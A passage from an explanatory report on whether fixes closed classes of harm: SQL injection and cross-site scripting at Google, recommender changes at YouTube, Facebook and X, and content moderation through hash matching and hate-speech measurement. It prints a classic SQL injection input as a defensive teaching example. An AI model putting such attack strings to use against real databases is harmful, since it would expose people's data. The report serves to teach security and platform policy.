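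In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public attack on the macOS kernel to succeed despite this protection, which Apple had spent five years building. With help from Mythos Preview, Calif's researchers went from finding the bugs to a working attack in about a week. The attack requires the attacker to be running a program on the Mac already, so it is much less alarming than one that arrives in a message. Still, tagging, like earlier kinds of hardening, leaves the bugs in the code, and a skilled team can sometimes find one that it doesn't cover.

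### Keeping data out of database commands

Safer languages do not prevent SQL injection, which has nothing to do with memory. SQL is the language in which programs send requests to a database. A shop's website might look up a customer's orders like this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Alice'
```

If the program pastes whatever a visitor types into the request, the visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The database then looks up orders where the customer is blank or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everyone's orders.

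A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE customer = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database has already worked out what the command means, so it treats the text purely as a name to look for, whatever it contains. (A language model has no such placeholder, because it reads instructions and data as one stream of text.)

Parameterised queries have been available for decades, but each one protects only a single request, so a programmer who forgets to use one among thousands of requests leaves that request vulnerable. Google uses the compiler to catch this mistake. The interface to Spanner, one of its main databases, accepts commands only as a special type, `TrustedSqlString`, which programmers can build from text written into the program itself or from other trusted sources. A program that tries to add a visitor's text to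 it will not compile. Kern describes SQL injection as "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code.

### Cross-site scripting at Google

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the same kind of mistake in a web page. If a site displays comments without checking them, someone can post a comment that contains a small program, and every reader's browser will run it. The program can act as the reader, for example by copying the reader's emails.

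The standard defence against cross-site scripting is to convert characters such as `<` into harmless codes before displaying them. The right conversion depends on whether the text will appear in a paragraph, a link or a script, and a programmer often can't tell whether somebody else has already converted it. A large web application may have hundreds of places where one omission would expose the whole site.

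Google again used types. Only tools that automatically apply the right conversion can create a value of type `SafeHtml`, and the functions that write to a page accept nothing else. A related feature, Trusted Types, makes the browser enforce a similar rule while the page runs.

Around 2014, each large application such as Gmail had tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year. By 2024, all the applications built on Google's protected frameworks, the shared code on which its teams build websites, together had a low single-digit number a year. Some of the remaining risk came from old components that Google had exempted from the rule. Google's *Secure by Design* reports that the hundreds of applications that had fully adopted the safest frameworks together had less than one XSS report a year over three years.

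These are Google's own figures, but they are unlikely to result from a lack of searching. Google pays outsiders who report such flaws, and reports fell even as it raised the rewards and the number of applications grew.

The fix needs some upkeep. Google lists 21 protections in its frameworks, and its security team adds more as researchers discover new attacks. But a small team maintains the safe coding tools for many thousands of programmers, who don't have to think about XSS. The effort doesn't have to grow with the number of websites, so XSS can reasonably be called closed for these applications.

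### Why the same flaws persist elsewhere

In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to break into MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies and governments use to exchange large files. The group stole data from more than 2,000 organisations, including personal details of tens of millions of people. Researchers had publicly described SQL injection in 1998, and by 2023 the remedy was standard textbook material.

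Other software has flaws like MOVEit's. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks XSS first and SQL injection second. The ranking combines how often people report each kind of flaw with how severe it is, so it partly reflects which flaws are easy to find. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applies the same method to 182 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In that list, XSS ranks tenth and SQL injection is not in the top ten, while two kinds of memory-safety bug, use-after-free and out-of-bounds writes, rank second and third. Attackers therefore use SQL injection less often than its rank in the Top 25 suggests, although MOVEit shows how much damage a single flaw can do.

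Google could close these classes because it controls its programmers' code, their tools and the rules for releasing software. It could change an interface, convert existing applications and reject code that didn't comply. Nobody has that authority over all the world's websites. Most public database libraries still accept commands as ordinary text, and removing that option would break a great many working programs. Site owners can also use Trusted Types, but they have to turn it on and fix whatever stops working.

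Each fix also covers only one kind of command. OS command injection, which ranks first among the flaws attackers exploited, happens when a program pastes a visitor's text into a command for the operating system. The mistake is the same as in SQL injection, but a safe database interface doesn't prevent it.

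## Have changes to recommendation algorithms reduced the harms blamed on them?

Google's engineers could prevent SQL injection in their own code because they could define the mistake exactly and make the compiler reject it. Critics of social media blame recommendation algorithms for radicalising viewers, dividing voters and keeping teenagers online too long, but nobody can identify a faulty line of code. YouTube and Facebook have changed their algorithms anyway, and researchers have tested other changes on tens of thousands of users.

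### How a recommender ranks posts

A recommender decides which posts or videos to show each user, and in what order. It usually starts by narrowing a huge number of items to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The recommender multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results and puts the candidates with the highest totals at the top.

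The weights matter a great deal. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe a point system that Facebook used from 2018 to measure how well its feed was doing. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Suppose a recommender used those points as weights to choose between two posts, with these invented probabilities:

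| Post | Like (1 point) | Emoji reaction (5 points) | Significant comment (30 points) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.60 |
| An insulting political post | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1.44 |

The political post scores much higher than the photo, although the user is almost twice as likely to respond to the photo. If every response counted for one point, the photo would score 0.23 and the political post 0.12. An angry comment also counts for as many points as a kind one.

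### Harm without a bug

A programmer can check a buffer overflow fix with a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards, but no such test exists for a recommender. Each video it suggests may be legal, and the user may enjoy it, so any harm comes from the pattern of suggestions over months. The recommender is also working as designed when it finds posts that people respond to. Fixing it means choosing a different goal, and the old goal usually earns the company money.

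It is also hard to establish that the recommender caused the harm, because someone who watches extremist videos may have gone looking for them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual methods can't settle this. Browsing records show what people watched, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Test accounts that blindly follow recommendations don't show what a real person with the same history would have chosen.

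### YouTube demotes borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included videos that promoted fake miracle cures or claimed the earth was flat. The videos stayed on the site and in search results, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

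YouTube identifies these videos by asking human evaluators to rate a sample, then training a model on their ratings to score the rest. In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that more than 30 such changes had reduced US watch time of borderline and harmful videos "coming from non-subscribed recommendations" by an average of 70% since January.

That figure covers only viewing that came through recommendations of videos from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. If this had been a fifth of all borderline viewing, a 70% fall in it would have cut the total by 14%.

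Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, measured the effect of the change from outside the company. Every day for 15 months, they collected YouTube's recommendations on the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They then used a text classifier to estimate how many of the 8 million recommended videos promoted conspiracy theories. The share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018, fell to 3% around the start of June 2019, and then crept up again. When the researchers gave more weight to recommendations on popular videos, conspiracy videos were only 40% less common in early 2020 than when YouTube announced the change.

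YouTube's 70% and this 40% can both be correct, because YouTube measured watch time and Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations. About 22% of the videos the researchers' classifier flagged were not conspiratorial, and they collected recommendations without logging in, so they missed personalized ones. The comparison also starts just after a boom in conspiracy videos, some of which might have faded anyway. But the rebound suggests that the demotion limited these recommendations without ending them. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommended videos on the topics YouTube had named, such as the flat earth, while other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly.

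Some of the attention may also have moved elsewhere. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) tracked links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit for eight months around the announcement. Sharing of videos that Faddoul's team had classified as conspiratorial declined on both sites, which is encouraging because YouTube controlled neither. But on Reddit, people began sharing more videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories. The makers of these videos may have switched to milder material that YouTube still recommended. Sharing of mainstream news videos also rose, so part of the increase may just reflect more links to YouTube.

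### Were people falling down rabbit holes?

The 2019 change responded to fears that YouTube's recommendations gradually led ordinary viewers towards extremism. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) looked for this pattern among 1,181 Americans, using a browser extension to record the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them between July and December 2020. The researchers used lists of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and of extremist channels, such as those run by white supremacists.

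The researchers counted a "rabbit hole" when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. Only 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. Most views came from people who subscribed to the channel they were watching, and about half came from links on other sites.

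Three per cent would still be 7.5 million people on a platform with about 250 million American users. Chen and colleagues also call their figure a lower bound and note that the people most susceptible to such videos may have found them before 2019.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested the causal effect of YouTube's recommendations with groups of four automated accounts. All four first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One account then watched the next 60 videos that person had chosen, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Across 125 such histories from 2021 and 2022, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had chosen. The difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right material. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right videos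 essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos.

These results are good news about YouTube after 2019, but they are weak evidence that the 2019 change worked, because nobody ran the same experiment before it. YouTube may have fixed a serious problem, or the problem may never have been as large as critics thought. An earlier study cited by Chen and colleagues gives some support to the second view. It covered browsing from 2016 to 2019, mostly before the change, and found that 36% to 41% of views of similar channels already came from other sites. The 2020 figure of about half is higher, as one would expect if recommendations had become less important, but it also includes arrivals from search engines, which the earlier study left out.

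### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing of videos and articles. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change.

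Hagey and Horwitz reviewed internal memos for The Wall Street Journal and found another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new formula therefore rewarded posts that provoked comments and reshares. Time on the site fell, but the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly held up better in the company's tests.

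The formula also rewarded anger. Facebook's data scientists wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the feed put his staff under "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti and the party had their own interests, since the change had cut BuzzFeed's traffic and politicians may like to blame an algorithm for their own negativity. But Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from Spain, Taiwan and India, and in the company's surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

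Part of Facebook's formula promoted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a long chain of reshares. Staff proposed weakening this part, which had reduced the spread of false content in early tests. In spring 2020 Facebook did so for posts about health and civic issues. When the team proposed extending the change to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to the manager who briefed him, he would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions the formula was meant to increase. About a year and a half later, Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

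The 2018 change, which Facebook presented as a remedy for passive viewing, caused a new harm that the company only partly corrected. Facebook's engineers had found the cause and had a promising fix, whereas no one had both for YouTube's supposed rabbit holes.

### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran a set of experiments. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes giving some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. The researchers recruited around 40,000 volunteers on Facebook and Instagram, according to the news story *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

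People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing party relative to one's own) did not measurably change.

In other experiments from the same project, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds or showed them less from politically like-minded sources, and polarisation again stayed the same. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting what participants saw from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% also had no measurable effect on attitudes. The average user had seen little of this material to begin with, so the cut removed few posts.

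Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes another of the project's experiments, which covered more than 35,000 users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. The effect on polarisation was close to zero. If leaving Facebook for six weeks doesn't make people less hostile to the other party, a better feed is unlikely to do so in that time.

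Critics later pointed out that Meta changed Facebook's feed partway through the chronological feed study. At the start of November 2020, it made 63 emergency changes to limit false claims about the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the comparison group, which was still using the algorithm. They estimated that views of misinformation fell by at least 24%, Courthouse News reports. The study therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and so overstated how well the ordinary algorithm kept out untrustworthy sources. The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the other experiments also found no effect.

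Facebook had the emergency changes ready to use, and they were a successful fix, at least when measured by exposures. It reversed changes to its post-election feed in December, according to a New York Times report cited in *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a dossier by the campaign group Accountable Tech.

### Switching it on, and changing what it favours

Switching an algorithm off may do little because its effects have already happened. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that tested this with 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and the researchers paid participants to use their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

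Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But when people switched the algorithm off, their opinions didn't move back. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because about three times as many participants started with the algorithm on as with it off. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

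A security patch is similarly limited, because it doesn't undo the theft of passwords an intruder has already taken. The study found no effect on polarisation or party loyalty in either direction, so the algorithm changed people's opinions on particular issues more than their feelings about the two parties.

Other researchers kept the algorithm but changed which posts ranked highly. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign (The Decoder, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*). For ten days, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down. Polarisation fell by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

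*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The test assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts while demoting insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points. American polarisation has been rising by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of it.

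| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Duration | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | about 40,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off, X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, X | 1,256 | 10 days | −2.1 points |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | 9,386 | 6 months | −1.5 points |

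The last two experiments had similar results, which makes it more likely that the effect is real, but it is still small. Stray and colleagues estimated the change in their main index of polarisation at 0.027 standard deviations, and they found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Only two of the five rankings significantly affected polarisation on their own. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

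The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the true effect of such a ranking could be larger.

### Teenagers

Experiments on the politics of adults provide little evidence about teenagers, for whom the main concerns are compulsive use, lost sleep and material that encourages self-harm or hatred. *Normalizing toxicity* used test accounts modelled on four types of young user. In five days, the share of misogynistic content in their "For You" feeds rose from 13% to 56%. For two of the four types, softer material then began to replace the most overt videos. The test shows how quickly a feed can change, but with four invented users it cannot show how many real teenagers see such a feed or how it affects them.

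The companies' main response has been to change the defaults. In September 2024 Instagram began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default. These accounts also filter sensitive content more strictly, silence notifications at night and suggest leaving the app after an hour. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. But a teenager can get around them by giving a false age, and can ignore the suggestion to leave.

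*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the former Facebook engineer Arturo Béjar with academics and child-safety groups, tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. It rated 30 (64%) as ineffective or no longer available and found that only eight worked as advertised. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. The child-safety groups were already critics of the company. The test also measured whether the features worked rather than whether teenagers were better off, which would require comparing the sleep or mental health of similar teenagers with and without the protections.

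American courts have begun to consider whether the design itself is at fault. On 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms. The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), rather than for any particular post. In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*).

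Meta appealed the jury verdict in July (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*). A second trial was due to begin that month. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled, and the plaintiff, a Florida teenager, then dropped his case against Meta days before the trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

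A jury can find that a product harmed one person even if its average effect on everyone else is small. Six million dollars is also very little to these companies. Facebook took in that much about every 37 minutes in 2020, when its revenue was $86 billion. The verdict matters more as a guide to what other claims might cost.

European regulators can order changes without proving harm to a particular child. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the finding.

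### Why the measured effects are small

The size of the changes probably doesn't explain why polarisation stayed the same in the 2020 experiments, which altered people's feeds drastically or removed them altogether. But these experiments affected the feeds of only a few thousand people, while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else. Facebook's 2018 change applied to everyone, and it changed what political parties chose to post. A platform-wide change in the other direction might make their posts less negative, but experiments on individual users would not detect that. The experiments also lasted months at most, while people form political loyalties over many years.

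Another explanation is that algorithms were never the main cause. This fits extremist videos on YouTube best, because the few people who watched them mostly subscribed to the channels and often arrived from other sites. It also fits polarisation in the United States, which was rising long before social media existed. But algorithms can still influence people. In the X experiment, an algorithm changed people's opinions in seven weeks, and switching it off did not change them back. Average effects can also hide serious harm to a small number of people.

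The companies' unwillingness to give up engagement helps explain which fixes reached the public. It explains less about the experiments, because researchers designed them. YouTube's demotion affected less than 1% of its videos. Facebook accepted a narrow fix for health and civic posts but held back the broad one because it might reduce interactions. Concern for customers' convenience had also delayed the AutoRun and macro fixes, but here the platforms' own revenue was at risk too.

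Changing the rankings may reduce revenue less than companies assume. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by about 22 seconds and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. A company that tested such rankings might find one that doesn't reduce its revenue.

That is less likely for teenagers, because the harm alleged in the lawsuits is heavy use itself. If removing endless scrolling helped a teenager stop at midnight instead of two in the morning, the platform would lose two hours of advertising.

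## Has content moderation closed any class of harmful content?

Ranking changes affect how many people see a post, while content moderation also determines whether it stays up. Moderators deal with everything from photographs of child abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere, to insults that one moderator would delete and another would leave alone. Platforms have had far more success with the photographs than with the insults.

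### From a rule to a removal

A platform writes rules, such as a ban on threats, and then has to find the posts that break them. Users report some, and software finds others by comparing uploads with a list of forbidden pictures and videos (hash matching). For everything else, the platform uses a classifier, a model trained on posts that people have labelled, to estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. The platform may delete a post with a very high score automatically and send a doubtful one to a human reviewer. An author who thinks the decision was wrong can usually appeal.

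Lowering the threshold for removal catches more harmful posts but also deletes more jokes, song lyrics and news reports. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

Mistakes are hard to avoid because violations are rare. Suppose that posts breaking a certain rule have a prevalence of 0.1% and, for simplicity, that every post gets the same number of views. A classifier catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million posts:

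| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 1,000 | 900 |
| Do not break it | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only 100 of the 999,000 harmless posts. That is a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than before.

User reports help because they narrow down which posts to check. If 5% of reported posts break the rule, 83% of the same classifier's flags are correct. But users can only report a post after seeing it, and members of a private group who enjoy such posts may never report them.

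### Matching known images

Hash matching avoids most of this problem. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed the best-known version, PhotoDNA, in 2009 to find copies of child-abuse images. An ordinary fingerprint of a file changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so PhotoDNA works from what the picture looks like. It converts the picture to shades of grey, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. These numbers are the hash. Two copies of a photograph in different sizes have nearly the same hash, and the software treats them as a match if the difference is small enough.

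An analyst has to confirm only once that a picture shows abuse. Its hash then goes onto a shared list, and every platform that uses the list can block copies without anyone looking at the picture again. This suits the problem well because much of the material being shared is copies. When Facebook examined the child-abuse material it had reported in October and November 2020, more than 90% was the same as, or visually similar to, material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of what it reported in those months.

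American platforms send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta sent more than 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 2.6 million in the fourth. Over 2 million of the fourth-quarter reports concerned shared or re-shared photos and videos. The figures count reports rather than children or distinct pictures, so a thousand people sharing one photograph can produce a thousand reports. A rise can mean that people shared more abuse material or that the platform got better at finding it.

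A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun to let platforms bundle reports about the same viral incident. End-to-end encryption also lowers the count without protecting children, because it prevents platforms from reading their users' messages.

Moderation has probably come closest to closing a class of harm by stopping people from sharing images on a blocklist, on platforms that check every upload. Each check takes little computation, and moderators don't have to do more work when more people try to share the same image. But platforms do not publish how many copies get through, and people can move to services that don't check.

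The class is also narrow, because a new photograph has no hash on the list until somebody finds and reports it. An image generator can produce any number of new pictures. Platforms can use classifiers to look for these, but classifiers estimate probabilities and therefore make errors.

### Eight hundred versions of one video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook's classifiers missed it. The company explained that the classifiers had been trained on few such videos and that the footage resembled video games, which people stream all the time.

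Once Facebook knew about the video, it could match copies. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million of them, blocking 1.2 million during upload. The other 300,000, or one in five, appeared on the site before Facebook removed them.

Many got through because people had altered them, for example by cropping the picture, adding a logo or filming a screen that was playing the video. Facebook eventually listed more than 800 visually distinct versions, each of which needed its own hash. A looser definition of a match would have caught more of them, but also more unrelated videos. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture changed.

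Platforms have become faster since then. When a gunman broadcast his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming site Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes of the first shots. But someone had saved a copy, and it drew more than 3 million views on Streamable, a smaller site.

### Facebook's hate-speech figures

People can express the same hatred in endless new words, so there is no list of hate speech to match posts against. Facebook measures the prevalence of hate speech by sampling content views, which gives more weight to posts that more people see, and having reviewers decide whether the post in each view broke the rules.

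In November 2020, Facebook published its first estimate of how often users saw hate speech, which was 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views in the previous quarter (Culliford, *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views*, Reuters). A year later the figure was about 3. At those rates, someone who looked at 300 posts a day would have seen a hateful one about every three days at first and every 11 days a year later. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) attributed the fall to better technology and to changes that reduced problematic content in the News Feed, so some of the improvement came from showing hateful posts to fewer people rather than removing them.

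Facebook also reported that, of the hate speech it acted on, it had found about 95% before any user complained. Critics thought this misleading, because leaked documents indicated that the company removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. Both numbers can be right. If users write 100,000 hateful posts, and Facebook removes 5,000 and finds 4,750 of those itself, its "proactive rate" is 95% even though 95,000 posts stay up.

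Prevalence is a better measure because it includes the posts that Facebook missed. The accounting firm EY audited Meta's figures and concluded in 2022 that they were fairly stated. But Meta still writes the rules that its reviewers apply, and an average over billions of views can hide a disaster in one country. In 2018 the company acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar (Fortune, 2025).

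### An outside count on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) independently measured hate speech on Twitter, now X, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million posted on one day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet using Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct. About 0.29% were hateful, or roughly 225,000 original tweets a day in those languages.

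Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The missing 20% is weak evidence of moderation, because ordinary tweets had disappeared almost as often. By contrast, being a scam raised a tweet's chance of removal by 29 percentage points, and containing adult content raised it by 17. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months, but the old moderation team stayed for about the first month and did not promptly remove even the most blatant violent tweets.

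The researchers then tested whether software could do better. No classifier they tried could find most of the hate without also flagging many innocent tweets, and GPT-5.1, a large language model, had the same weakness. The classifiers often mistook swearing for hate or flagged people who quoted hateful remarks to object to them.

But they were good at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so human reviewers could start there. In a simulation, Twitter's reported number of moderators would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English alone and 7.9% for all eight languages.

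Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Twitter's evident ability to remove scams is strong but limited evidence for this. Their proposal would contain hate speech much better but would not close this class of harm, because the platform would have to pay the 7.9% every year and a fifth of the exposure would remain.

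### Meta relaxes its rules

In January 2025 Meta deliberately weakened its moderation, which offers a rare test of the effects. Meta (2026) describes the changes. The company rewrote its hateful conduct policy to allow more discussion of topics like immigration and gender. It focused its automated searches on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and began to rely on user reports for milder ones. It also required much more confidence before removing a post. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer who later tested Instagram's safety features for teenagers, told the Associated Press that the cutback in searches for bullying, harassment and self-harm worried him more than the end of fact-checking, which got most of the attention.

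Violent and graphic content on Facebook has the clearest series of figures since then:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

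The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but the relaxed rules explain only part of the increase. The best evidence that they contributed is a rise in the second quarter of 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed to "changes we made to reduce mistakes". The much larger jump by the third quarter came mostly from relabelling, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026, which makes the latest figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

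Other categories changed less. In the first quarter of 2025, most categories on Facebook stayed about the same, but bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, after Meta used large language models to find posts that its older systems had missed (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

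Meta achieved its aim of reducing wrongful removals, cutting mistakes in the United States by more than 75% by mid-2025. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, objects that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. A platform that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy makes half as many mistakes. The share of removals that are correct is a fairer measure. On Facebook it was about 91% in mid-2026, compared with the 80–90% implied by Meta's estimate for December 2024, so accuracy improved, but by much less than the 75% figure suggests.

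The trend in hate speech is harder to judge. Meta says that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). But the company had narrowed its definition, so some posts that would have counted in 2024 no longer did. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018.

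The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress, using the same definitions throughout. Between the six months before the change and the six months after, abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to ASIS International (2026). Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000, according to Social Media Today.

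These increases are too large to dismiss, especially as the earlier period included a presidential election. But they may overstate the effect of weaker moderation. Meta started recommending more political posts at the same time, which would have brought politicians more comments of every kind, and a new administration had just taken office. Weaker moderation alone probably caused much less than a tripling. Meta's own figures, which cover all of Facebook, suggest that milder harms partially returned when Meta reduced moderation.

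User reports also work only if somebody acts on them. In early 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported to Instagram 253 accounts and posts that it considered clear violations. According to Israel National News, Instagram removed 19 and replied in 20 cases that it did not have the capacity to review the report. The League chose the examples itself, and one round of tests cannot show whether the system has got worse.

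### Corrections that arrive late

Meta also ended its American fact-checking programme and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only when enough contributors who have usually disagreed with each other rate it as helpful. This keeps out most partisan notes, but contributors take time to agree and may never do so on the most divisive subjects.

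Most of the evidence comes from X, which developed the system. Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and Saveski (2025) compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had happened before the note arrived.

Many useful notes never appear. In 2024 CCDH collected 283 misleading posts about the American election for which users had written accurate notes. For 209 of these posts (74%), X had not shown the note to all users. CCDH did not choose the posts at random, but delay and disagreement are part of how the notes system works. A note is an instance fix that usually comes after most of the damage.

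### Grok and the return of an old harm

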